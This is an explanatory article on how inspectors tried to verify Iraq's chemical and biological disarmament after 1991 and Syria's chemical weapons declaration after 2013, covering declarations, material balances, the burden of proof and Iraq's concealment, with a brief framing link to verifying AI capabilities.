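# Iraq's unprovable disarmament and Syria's incomplete chemical declaration: two failures of verification and what they mean for AI

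## What were Iraq and Syria required to prove, and to whom?

Iraq and Syria both said they had given up banned weapons, and many outsiders misjudged both claims. Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons and part of its chemical arsenal in 1991, and UN inspectors supervised the destruction of the other chemical weapons that it handed over or that they found. Iraq had little left by 2003, when a US-led coalition invaded, citing Iraq's supposed weapons as its main public reason. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013 and had given up its declared stockpile by 2014. It had kept some weapons, though governments and journalists widely described it as disarmed, and in 2017 it used sarin, a nerve agent, against civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun, as Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* recounts.

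Anyone checking that a state or company had given up an AI capability would face the same problem. Legal texts from 1991 for Iraq and 2013 for Syria set out what each state had to prove and who would judge the proof. The differences between those texts explain part of what went wrong.

### What a weapons programme leaves behind

Inspectors who check a claim of disarmament look for much more than finished bombs. A chemical programme centres on its agents, poisons such as mustard gas, which blisters skin and lungs, or sarin and tabun, which attack the nervous system. Chemists make these from precursors, chemicals that often also have ordinary industrial uses. Armies deliver them in munitions such as bombs, rockets and missile warheads, which may be stored filled or empty. Inspectors also look for the plants that make the agent and load it into munitions, the laboratories and test ranges, the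 purchase and production records, and the people who know how to rebuild the programme. In early 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, planned a fresh start in Syria with an inventory of "sites, equipment, munitions, chemicals, documents, people, and facilities", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025).

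Some chemical weapons equipment is easy to move or disguise. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept part of its equipment for making chemical bombs at a sugar factory in Mosul, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by the UN inspection body UNMOVIC. Biological weapons are even harder to verify, because a small seed culture can grow into a large stock and the fermenters that grow anthrax also grow harmless products. After the war, Iraq converted its main biological weapons plant to civilian use to hide its earlier purpose. Nuclear programmes are easier to verify in one respect, because a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large installations to make and which inspectors can weigh.

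### Iraq: the terms of a ceasefire

By January 1991 Iraq had a large arsenal of chemical weapons, biological weapons and ballistic missiles, and was trying to develop a nuclear weapon. It had used chemical weapons extensively in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. After the US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the formal ceasefire. The Council adopted it on 3 April by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining.

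Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical and biological weapons, the plants and laboratories used to develop and make them, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It had fifteen days to submit a formal declaration of what it held, with locations, amounts and types. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the places Iraq had listed and any others the commission chose. Iraq had to hand its chemical and biological items over to UNSCOM, but could destroy its missiles itself under UNSCOM's supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the nuclear programme and take exclusive control of any material that Iraq could use in a bomb.

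The wording about supervision mattered a great deal because inspectors could strike a weapon off the account if they watched Iraq destroy it, but a weapon Iraq destroyed alone stayed on the account until somebody could show what had happened to it.

Iraq also had to pledge never to acquire such weapons again and to accept open-ended monitoring, so a single successful inspection could not fulfil the obligation. UNSCOM's inspections stopped in December 1998, and there were then no UN weapons inspectors in the country for almost four years. The Council created a successor, UNMOVIC, through resolution 1284 in 1999, but it did not begin inspecting until 27 November 2002.

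The inspectors reported to the Security Council, which decided whether Iraq had complied. Under resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, most importantly oil, would end only "upon Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" required by the disarmament paragraphs. The ban had no expiry date, and each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, so any one of them could keep it in place by refusing to agree that Iraq had complied.

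### Syria: a treaty with a special timetable

Syria came under inspection after a chemical attack killed civilians in a suburb of Damascus on 21 August 2013 and the United States threatened military strikes. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. That day Syria formally joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty under which nearly every state has renounced such weapons.

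OPCW's *Article III* sets out the Convention's declaration duty. Within 30 days of the treaty entering into force for it, a state must declare whether it has any chemical weapons, give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory, and submit a general plan for destroying them. The state must declare the weapons it holds now, but the duty goes back to 1 January 1946 for production plants, for laboratories and test sites built or used mainly to develop chemical weapons, and for transfers of weapons or production equipment to or from other countries. A state must therefore account for its programme's past as well as its remaining stock. It may leave out only weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and never dug up, or dumped at sea before 1985.

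The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, set a faster schedule for Syria in its decision of 27 September, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) (EC-M-33/DEC.1). Syria had already submitted a first list on 19 September. It now had seven days to add the name and quantity of every chemical in the stockpile, including precursors, the number of munitions of each type, filled and unfilled, and the geographic coordinates of every storage, production and research site. The full Article III declaration was due 30 days after the decision, about two and a half weeks sooner than the Convention would have required. In the middle of a civil war, Syria had to destroy its production, mixing and filling equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014.

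The OPCW's staff, its Technical Secretariat, had to start inspecting by 1 October and visit every listed facility within 30 days of the decision. They also had to inspect any further site that another member state named as part of the programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted.

The Security Council endorsed this plan the same evening in resolution 2118. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) contains the full text and a summary of the debate. The resolution bound Syria to the OPCW's decision and gave inspectors "immediate and unfettered" access to all sites and to any individual whom the OPCW had grounds to think important. It also called for monthly progress reports. The OPCW issued the 152nd of them in May 2026.

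### How verification by declaration works

Inspectors in both Iraq and Syria started from the state's own declaration rather than searching the whole country. They visited the listed sites, counted and sampled what they found, and compared the declaration with evidence from suppliers, overhead images, documents and interviews. When the evidence contradicted the declaration, or nothing supported it, they asked the state to explain. The state answered with records, witnesses or an amended declaration, and the inspectors checked again. In one recent round in Syria, inspectors found 42 undeclared aerial bombs in May 2026, the country's new government added them to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

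When inspectors cannot settle a question with the evidence they have, it becomes an unresolved issue (the OPCW says "outstanding issue"). By March 2003 UNMOVIC had used a database of about a million entries to identify about 100 of these for Iraq, which it sorted into 29 clusters. For each cluster it gave the background, including Iraq's statements and UNSCOM's earlier findings, followed by its own assessment and suggestions for how Iraq could resolve the issues. Some issues stayed open because Iraq had offered no convincing evidence. Evidence conflicted with Iraq's statements in only a few cases. An unresolved issue therefore usually meant that proof was missing, not that inspectors had found signs of hidden weapons.

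The Council had tried to protect Iraq from demands that grew each time Iraq met them. In resolution 1284, the Council insisted on a "clearly defined and precise" statement of what Iraq still had to do. UNMOVIC took this seriously, but admitted that it could generally describe a problem more easily than list every way of solving it. A state that has lost its records may not know what would satisfy the inspectors, and the inspectors may not know either.

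When a state amends its declaration, it brings the account closer to the truth but also shows that the earlier version was wrong. Iraq filed new biological, chemical and missile declarations in 1996 and 1997, and UNSCOM was still trying to verify them when its inspections ended.

### Accuracy and completeness

Inspectors check whether a declaration is accurate, meaning that it correctly describes what it lists, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

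Inspectors test the accuracy of a declaration by visiting the sites it lists. If a state declares a number of empty bombs in a warehouse at given coordinates, a team can go there and count them. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), an introduction for students from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), describes the OPCW's routine inspections as visits to declared sites to verify the accuracy of what states have submitted.

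To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors must look for what it omits, and the declaration does not show where that would be. Broad legal access does not solve this problem. UNSCOM could designate any location in Iraq and the OPCW could enter any site in Syria, but inspectors still had to know where to look, and the people who knew best were often the officials who had written the declaration. A visit that finds nothing rules out only the building inspected, and only for that day.

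The OPCW could confirm the destruction of facilities and chemicals that Syria declared, but not that Syria had declared everything. In *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW's Director-General confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, but said that after twelve years the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others.

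Inspectors can test completeness indirectly with a material balance, which compares what a state made or imported with what it used, destroyed or still has. Suppose a state bought 100 tonnes of a precursor and can show that it turned 60 into agent, destroyed 25 and still holds 5. The missing 10 tonnes may be in a bunker, may have leaked away or burned in an air raid, or may never have existed because a clerk wrote down the wrong figure. Inspectors cannot tell from the balance which of these is true. A balance of zero does not prove completeness either, because it leaves out any purchase that nobody recorded.

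A declaration of no activity is even harder to prove. Iraq declared that it had carried on no banned activity from the end of 1998 to late 2002, when there were no inspectors in the country, so there were no declared quantities to balance. UNMOVIC held that even this declaration "needs to be supported by evidence", though it is not obvious what evidence of inactivity would look like.

### Who loses when the evidence runs out

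Evidence of completeness nearly always falls short, so much depends on the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the burden is on the prosecution, but the Security Council put it on Iraq, which had to declare its weapons and supply evidence that inspectors could verify. The trade ban stayed until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished.

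The rule was less clear for Syria, and the ministers who had just voted for resolution 2118 described it differently in the same meeting. According to the United Nations summary, John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, told the Council that the Assad regime carried the burden of meeting the resolution's terms. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that violations must be "100 per cent proven". Kerry was talking about compliance and Lavrov about evidence, so in a sense both were right. Syria had to declare everything, and the OPCW could withhold its approval for as long as it had doubts. In resolution 2118 the Council also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria failed to comply. But the resolution named no measures, so the Council would have to vote again to impose any. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto them,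 whereas in Iraq's case a veto could prolong the penalties.

Whoever sets the burden of proof chooses which of two mistakes to risk. If a state must prove that it has disarmed, people are more likely to conclude that it is hiding weapons when it has none (a false alarm), because an honest government that burned its files can look just like a dishonest one. If its accusers must prove that it has kept weapons, people are more likely to conclude that it has disarmed when it hasn't (a false reassurance), because a careful cheat leaves little proof. Inspectors need better evidence to make both mistakes less likely.

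The inspectors made neither mistake outright. UNMOVIC's March 2003 list consisted of open questions, and the OPCW never confirmed that Syria's declaration was complete. Both bodies in effect said that they did not know. Governments had to act on that answer, which meant deciding, openly or not, who should get the benefit of the doubt.

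## Why could Iraq not show that its weapons were gone?

In the summer of 1991, Iraqi scientists and soldiers blew up, burned, melted down and buried a large part of the country's banned arsenal with no inspector present. In March 2003, Iraq was still trying to prove that it had done so. By then, inspectors had good evidence that Iraq had destroyed weapons at several of the places it named, but they could not determine how many, and much of the dispute was about quantities.

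### The secret destruction of 1991

Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare everything in April 1991. Iraqi leaders decided to hide weapons, precursors and equipment because they expected inspections to be a brief nuisance, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004). The report came from the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85. It declared 30 "special" warheads, built for chemical or biological agents, and kept back 45. It declared no biological weapons. These figures come from a text written from UNSCOM's side, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) put online.

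The plan failed within three months. In late June an IAEA team led by David Kay tried to enter sites at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah. Iraqis fired warning shots, but the team still got photographs and video of undeclared uranium enrichment equipment. Senior Iraqis feared another war with the United States, and the government ordered the hidden weapons to be eliminated.

Accounts differ on who ordered the destruction. Iraq told the UN that the instruction came in early July from Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of military industry. After Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq also blamed him for the concealment. Mahmud Faraj Bilal, the scientist who directed the work, told the Iraq Survey Group that General Amer Rashid contacted him at the end of June and gave him 48 hours to destroy every hidden chemical and biological munition. Bilal said this was impossible, and Rashid told him to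 use the air force and the missile force. Elsewhere, the Iraq Survey Group's report attributes the order to Saddam. These accounts could all be true, since orders pass down a chain of command, but UNMOVIC was still asking for the written orders on the warheads twelve years later.

Iraq said its teams destroyed more than 28,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, about 30 tonnes of precursors for sarin and the related agent cyclosarin, and more than 200 tonnes of precursors for VX, a highly toxic nerve agent. It said it had also destroyed all its biological weapons and bulk biological agent, along with missiles, launchers and missile fuel. UNSCOM later supervised the destruction of about 28,000 more chemical munitions. If Iraq's figures are right, about half of the chemical munitions it disposed of after the war were destroyed without outside witnesses.

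Iraq revealed in March 1992 that it had destroyed missiles and chemical munitions, but said nothing about the biological weapons until 1995. It said it had never meant to mislead anyone, and that declaring the items "would complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". UNMOVIC thought there was probably another reason: Iraq's first declaration had been badly incomplete, and destroying the undeclared surplus brought what inspectors might find closer to what Iraq had told them. Iraq had also followed no rule in choosing what to hide, so inspectors could not work out from a general policy what it had hidden.

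In November 1997 Iraq wrote to the Security Council that the destruction had gone "entirely unrecorded", since it was "not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". That reason is believable, at least for an operation that officials wanted finished in 48 hours, but the claim that nothing was recorded was too sweeping. The Iraq Survey Group noted that Iraq did produce supporting documents for 527 bombs and for the 45 special warheads. UNSCOM also knew of two inventory diaries from the period when Iraq said it had destroyed its missile fuel, but Iraq replied that it did not have them. The inspectors therefore had incomplete records and some reason to think that more existed.

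Iraq then lied about details of the destruction. It declared that 15 special warheads had reached a site called Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that its men had destroyed them there the next day, and it supplied a document to support this. UNSCOM's aerial photographs of Nibai from 9 July showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. Iraq also said it had destroyed missile launchers at Bismayah in July. Photographs again showed no activity, and in August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October, after coaching its witnesses in the earlier story for six years. According to the UNSCOM text from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraqis had also planted, moved and removed wreckage at some sites, though other Iraqi accounts proved correct. Most of these falsehoods concerned when and where Iraq had destroyed a weapon, but they gave inspectors little reason to trust its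 word on how many it had destroyed.

### Why the account would not balance

The inspectors calculated Iraq's material balance by taking what it had made or imported and subtracting what it had fired in war, what enemy bombing had destroyed, what had leaked or spoiled, and what Iraq itself had destroyed, with or without supervision. Each figure had some error, and these errors accumulated in the result.

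Iraq's mustard shells show how small errors in the records could look like missing weapons. Iraq declared that it had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, mostly mustard, that it had fired more than 54,000 of them between 1984 and 1988, and that 13,500 were left before the Gulf War. About 550 mustard shells were missing from the later accounts. (The figures are rounded, so subtracting them does not give 550.) Suppose that each of the three figures was accurate to one per cent, which would be remarkable for an army at war. The possible errors are then 700, 540 and 135 shells. If the errors are independent, the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of about 900 shells. If they all widen the gap, they add up to 1,375. Both totals are larger than 550, so the gap could arise with no hidden shells. An Iraqi commission offered much the same explanation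 in March 2003, when it told UNMOVIC that the declaration rested on approximations. The inspectors could not simply accept this, because they had opened some of Iraq's old mustard shells and found the agent still highly pure after more than twelve years. If the 550 shells did exist, they would have been usable weapons.

Errors entered the account at every stage. UNSCOM asked Iraq's main suppliers how many rocket warheads and shells they had sold to it, but they did not answer. Coalition bombing had buried tens of pieces of chemical equipment under collapsed buildings, where nobody could count them. The balance for one precursor was negative because UNSCOM had destroyed more of it than Iraq had declared available. A stock cannot be negative, so at least one of the records must have been wrong, in a direction that had nothing to do with hiding weapons.

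Iraq also left some of its destruction unrecorded, and that amount could be almost any size. UNSCOM could not account for some 16,000 unfilled munitions as well as the 550 filled with mustard. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, attributed this mainly to the destruction Iraq had carried out alone in 1991. It also recorded a gap of around 4,000 tons in the accounting for key precursors.

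The method worked for some things. UNSCOM was satisfied that it could account for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. The missiles were large and few enough to count one by one, and UNSCOM could not confirm that Iraq had ever had a second supplier. But Iraq could offer no documents for the missiles' fuel, and about 50 of the warheads were missing from the wreckage. UNMOVIC later reopened the missile count too, because it doubted Iraq's claim that it had used 14 valuable Scuds as practice targets.

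### The R-400 bombs

The R-400 was an aircraft bomb that Iraq began making in 1990 for chemical agents and then adapted for biological ones. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had made 1,200, but it raised the total to 1,550 after admitting to the biological programme in 1995. Iraq said it had filled 157 of them with biological agents, sent them to an airstrip and a firing range, and destroyed them in July or August 1991. It also said that coalition bombing had destroyed some of the chemical bombs and that it had melted down rejects and spares.

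UNSCOM could not account for at least 300 to 350 bombs. Iraq had only one document as evidence of the melting, and it did not specifically mention R-400s. An Iraqi general said that the list of bombs, with their contents and serial numbers, no longer existed. A photograph also showed biological R-400s at Al Walid air base in October 1991, at least a month after the declared destruction and at neither of the declared places. The photograph was much stronger evidence against Iraq's account than the missing bombs were, because a clerical error could not explain the bombs' presence at the air base.

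UNMOVIC suggested that Iraq hand over any remaining bombs and moulds, provide more documents on production, inventory and delivery, explain the code it had used to mark the contents, and show that the production line had stopped after September 1990. Most of this required documents that Iraq said it had destroyed.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had scattered about 1,024 R-400 chemical bombs around its air bases, left some undeclared, and destroyed those in place. Several sources also told the group that Iraqi forces had dropped a small share of the bombs on Shia rebels in March 1991. The UN had counted those bombs as accounted for, so one of the errors in the weapons balance concerned bombs that no longer existed.

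### VX

Iraq declared that it had made 2.4 tonnes of VX in 1987 and 1988 and another 1.5 tonnes in 1990. It said that all of it had spoiled, and that its staff had got rid of the first lot in 1988 and the second in the summer of 1991. It also said it had never put VX into a weapon, except for three bombs and a rocket filled for tests.

The gap was mainly in the precursors. A panel of international experts convened by UNSCOM in February 1998 concluded that Iraq might have been able to make 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before January 1991, though of uncertain quality. This estimate of capacity is easy to misread as an estimate of stock.

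Iraq offered four lists of munitions and chemicals from December 1990 and January 1991, none of which included VX, as proof that it had no VX left by then. But Iraq also said that it had made 1.5 tonnes of VX in 1990 and kept it until the following summer, and UNMOVIC pointed out that the lists omitted this VX. Either the lists were incomplete or Iraq's account was wrong, and in both cases the lists could not prove that Iraq had no other VX. When asked why it had almost no records for 1990, Iraq produced handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy any evidence of VX.

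Laboratory tests did not settle the matter. In spring 1998, tests for UNSCOM found VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed in 1991. In a second round, one laboratory found a substance that could have come from a nerve agent or possibly from a detergent, and two others found no such substance. Iraq denied that the first results were authentic.

UNMOVIC wanted Iraq to present its leftover precursors or show that it had used, destroyed or lost them. It also wanted Iraq's papers on VX, including the decision to abandon it, and an explanation for the missing entry in the lists. Bilal later told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had dumped 1.5 tons of spoiled VX at its main chemical weapons plant and destroyed 157 tons of one precursor and 55 tons of another. UNSCOM excavations had already found an amount of the first precursor that roughly matched his figure.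 The Survey Group judged that Iraq could not have made nerve agents in 2003 without importing key chemicals, but it still described the traces on the warheads as unexplained.

### Anthrax and its growth media

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, nearly all in 1990, and said that it had poured the remainder away at Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, in July and August 1991. UNSCOM found live anthrax at the dump, so Iraq had disposed of some there. To check the declared total, UNSCOM worked out how much Iraq could have made. The available equipment could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and the missing growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, could have produced 15,000 to 25,000.

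Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media, and UNMOVIC found that the overall account balanced to within a few per cent. That margin was about a tonne, far more than Iraq would have needed to grow the anthrax that UNMOVIC suspected it of hiding. Iraq had written off 167 kilograms of one critical ingredient as lost or stolen, which was enough of it for all the suspected anthrax. UNMOVIC decided that it was not worth pressing Iraq further on this ingredient, because no answer was likely to make the figure more precise.

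UNMOVIC based its estimate of hidden anthrax on other grounds. It had what it called credible information that Iraq's stocks of biological agents in January 1991 had been 7,000 litres larger than declared. Iraq had been planning aircraft spray tanks that would have needed a lot of anthrax. UNSCOM had also found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had made none. UNMOVIC calculated that the fermenters there and at Al Hakam could have produced about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of 1991. It also thought that Iraq had moved its bulk stocks away from Al Hakam before the bombing began, and doubted that anyone would have brought them back in July, when inspectors might arrive at any moment. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and might still exist.

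The reasoning is careful and most of its steps are plausible, but the only physical evidence in the published argument is the traces at the vaccine plant. Much of the rest is inferred from what a sensible government would have done, yet an Iraqi general had described the biological programme of those months as "hasty, unplanned and badly conceived". Even if Iraq made the extra anthrax, it could have destroyed it later or somewhere else. UNMOVIC allowed for this and asked for proof of any such destruction, along with fermenter records for January 1991 and an explanation of the traces and the missing media.

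Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group's work in 2004, told a US Senate committee that October that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles of biological and chemical weapons after the 1991 war. This judgement covers the stockpiles as a whole and does not include how many litres of agent Iraq had made.

### The air force record

Iraq declared that it had dropped about 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran. In December 2002, it gave UNMOVIC a document from its own air force headquarters that put the number at about 13,000. If the air force figure was right, 6,526 bombs that Iraq had declared as used were unaccounted for, about twelve times the number of missing mustard shells. The document created this gap even though nobody had found a bomb.

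Iraq replied that one of its officers had compiled the document in 1995, seven years after the war with Iran ended, and that it left out three air bases whose records had been destroyed in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003. It asked for credible evidence of how many bombs Iraq had imported, made and used, and for the officer's name and whereabouts. The second request seems more useful, because an interview with the officer might have shown whether he had really lacked those records.

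The Iraq Survey Group found no hidden reserve of bombs, so Iraq's explanation, or another clerical one, is by far the most likely. The finding does not show which of the two totals was more accurate.

### Digging for proof in 2003

In February 2003 Iraq tried to make up for the missing records with physical evidence by excavating Al Azzizziyah, the firing range where it said it had destroyed its R-400 biological bombs. UNSCOM had supervised a dig there in 1997 that found three intact bombs and fragments of about twenty more before the danger from unexploded munitions stopped the work. By late February Iraq was reporting two complete bombs and the remains of what it said were 118 others, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). By 3 March the count had reached eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments.

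If each base plate represents one bomb, the two digs found the remains of roughly 125 bombs, compared with the 157 biological bombs Iraq had declared. Some of the fragments had the black stripe and inner coating that marked the biological version. Iraq had therefore destroyed bombs there, and some of them were almost certainly biological.

UNMOVIC still thought the dig was unlikely to resolve the issue. The base plate of a biological R-400 looks the same as that of a chemical one, and may be identical to that of the ordinary imported bomb that Iraq had copied. Tests had not confirmed what the bombs had contained. Most importantly, UNMOVIC did not know how many R-400s Iraq had made. If Iraq had dug up all 157, the inspectors could have confirmed that part of the declaration, but they still could not have ruled out the existence of more bombs.

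Measuring liquids was harder. UNSCOM had taken samples where Iraq said it had dumped VX. The breakdown products it found confirmed that there had been VX, but it could not work out how much. It also found traces of a chemical used to preserve VX, over a wider and deeper area than the few grams that Iraq had declared could explain. In February 2003 Iraq proposed ways to measure the VX and one of its precursors in the ground, and suggested using advanced technology at the anthrax dump as well. UNMOVIC discussed the proposals but doubted that the margin of error would be small enough to be useful. Twelve years of decay and seepage had made it hard to tell a large spill from a small one.

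A perfect measurement would not have been enough either. UNMOVIC told Iraq that the real question about the VX was whether the 1990 batch had been pure and stable enough to store, and testing the soil at the dump could hardly settle that. Even if the precursor in the ground had matched the declared amount to the kilogram, the inspectors would still have known nothing about any precursor Iraq had not dumped there.

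Witnesses might have done more to show that the weapons were gone. During February Iraq gave UNMOVIC lists of people who had taken part in the destruction. But when UNMOVIC asked 28 Iraqis to speak without a government observer present, none agreed at first, and only three had agreed by the talks on 8 February. Iraq also set up a commission to search for documents under Amer Rashid, the general who, by Bilal's account, had passed on the 1991 order to destroy the weapons. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, had to report to the Security Council while this work was still going on, and the invasion began before the work could be finished.

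### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could enter any building and question officials who no longer served Saddam. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical munitions. According to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004), Duelfer concluded that Iraq had no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme when the coalition invaded.

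Even so, the Survey Group never fully accounted for Iraq's weapons. It relied heavily on Bilal for its account of the chemical and biological destruction, which it called "a weakness in our analysis". Other officials confirmed parts of his story and UNSCOM's excavations had confirmed others, but the Survey Group could not check all of it on the ground. It based its conclusion on a coherent account from the man in charge and a long search that found no stockpile or production line.

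Bilal also described a stock that the UN had never heard of. Iraq had stored 10 tons of a mustard precursor in the city of Samarra, and his teams forgot about it when they destroyed everything else. They burned it a month later, when somebody remembered it, but Iraq never declared it. If inspectors had found a purchase record for those 10 tons in 2002, they would have seen no trace of what had happened to the precursor, just as if Iraq had hidden it.

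Iraq was "largely disarmed" in 2003 in the sense that it had no militarily usable stockpile of chemical or biological weapons and no programme making more, but it was not in full compliance. Its Al Samoud 2 missile flew up to 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and it had bought engines for the missile in breach of the arms embargo. Iraq had declared the missile, and it began destroying its stock on 1 March 2003 at UNMOVIC's demand. It never declared the secret laboratories that its intelligence service had run to test poisons. Iraq also kept its chemists and much of its civilian chemical industry, and the Iraq Survey Group thought it could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months if it had chosen to.

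### The old munitions

Iraq still had some chemical munitions. In January 2003 UNMOVIC inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse south-west of Baghdad, and six more soon turned up at another depot. Iraq said it had overlooked the first group since 1991, when it moved about 2,000 such rockets to the site for the Gulf War. UNMOVIC took the find as a sign that Iraq had no complete and accurate inventory of these weapons. If so, Iraq could not have written a complete declaration even if it had wanted to.

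The Survey Group had the same experience on a larger scale. From May 2004 it recovered dozens of shells and rockets, including a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb. All of them appeared to date from before the 1991 war. The group could not tell whether Iraq had declared them or had tried to destroy them, and it warned that more might turn up. It also remained worried about the 550 mustard shells, because it had reports that they were still intact somewhere unknown.

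A New York Times investigation in 2014 revealed that American troops had come across thousands of old chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. All were made before the 1991 war, and most were corroded or otherwise degraded, but some of the contents were still dangerous. Mustard agent lasts for decades, whereas Iraq's nerve agents had often degraded within months.

These finds show that Iraq's declaration was incomplete by thousands of items. If disarmament means that no chemical shell remains in the country, Iraq had not disarmed. But the governments that went to war had alleged that Iraq had a working arsenal and active programmes to add to it. Rusting shells from the 1980s, many of which Iraq had probably lost track of, are not evidence of either. Iraq had filled well over 100,000 chemical munitions, so a few thousand undeclared ones are a few per cent of the total, about the margin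 of error one could expect in its records.

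## Why did Iraq act as if it had something to hide?

Through most of the 1990s, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of buildings, lied about past programmes and usually admitted things only after being caught. This continued after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. Nearly all the weapons were gone, but most foreign governments concluded that Iraq was protecting weapons. Scholars have suggested that Iraqi leaders behaved this way because they feared being punished for confessing, feared for Saddam's life, or wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had weapons.

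The evidence on motives is unusually good. Saddam's government taped its high-level meetings, and US forces captured many of the tapes in 2003. American interrogators also questioned Saddam and many of his ministers. The tapes and the interrogations support different conclusions about Iran, the subject on which scholars disagree most.

### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argued that Iraq's first lies left it with no good option. The sanctions would stay if it kept denying, but admitting more would prove that its earlier declarations had been false, which also made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Her sources include captured Iraqi records, the private papers of Iraqi scientists and officials, and UN files.

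In a 2023 lecture, Braut-Hegghammer traced the problem to the weeks before inspectors first arrived in 1991. Iraqi scientists advised telling the UN everything, because they did not think anyone could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel overruled them, and Iraq declared only what it thought outsiders already knew. After Kay's team photographed the uranium equipment that summer, Hans Blix, who then ran the IAEA, offered Iraqi officials an excuse by suggesting that perhaps they had read the resolution differently and thought they did not have to declare the equipment. They replied that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, but within days they admitted that it had had one.

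US officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat" and took it as a sign of bad faith. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) puts more of the blame on the governments making the threats. A threat works only if its target expects compliance to end the punishment, and Pauly argues that Iraqi leaders gradually stopped expecting this. In August 1991, soon after the secret destruction, Saddam complained on tape that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In early 1995, when his deputy prime minister Tariq Aziz brought him new questions about missiles, he grumbled that inspectors closed a file and then started looking for its key.

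Saddam had grounds for this view. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that its strategy depended on a credible promise to lift sanctions, and that lifting them was "politically untenable for the American leadership". In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. At a meeting in 1998, Saddam told colleagues that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in about three years and that the last 5 per cent might take another ten. Given the missing records from 1991, even ten years may have been too short an estimate. He also told them that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw".

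Fear of confessing explains why Iraq admitted the truth gradually, each time conceding only what inspectors had already found. But, as Pauly concedes, it does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he had little reason to expect any reward.

### The admissions of 1995

By early 1995 UNSCOM had gathered what UNMOVIC later called overwhelming evidence of a biological weapons programme, which Iraq still denied. On a tape from May, senior officials argue about whether to admit it. Aziz wanted to, because Russia and France could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamel feared that an admission would lead to more questions about missiles and the nuclear programme. Iraq had hidden its biological work inside its chemical declarations, as Braut-Hegghammer explains, so correcting one account would make inspectors reopen the others. Kamel suggested asking specialists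 for a way to explain 17 tons of biological material without admitting what it had been for.

The officials compromised. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but said it had never put them into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls this claim ridiculous, since a state has little reason to make so much agent and load none of it. Even so, there was talk in the Security Council of easing sanctions. On 17 July Saddam threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council lifted them.

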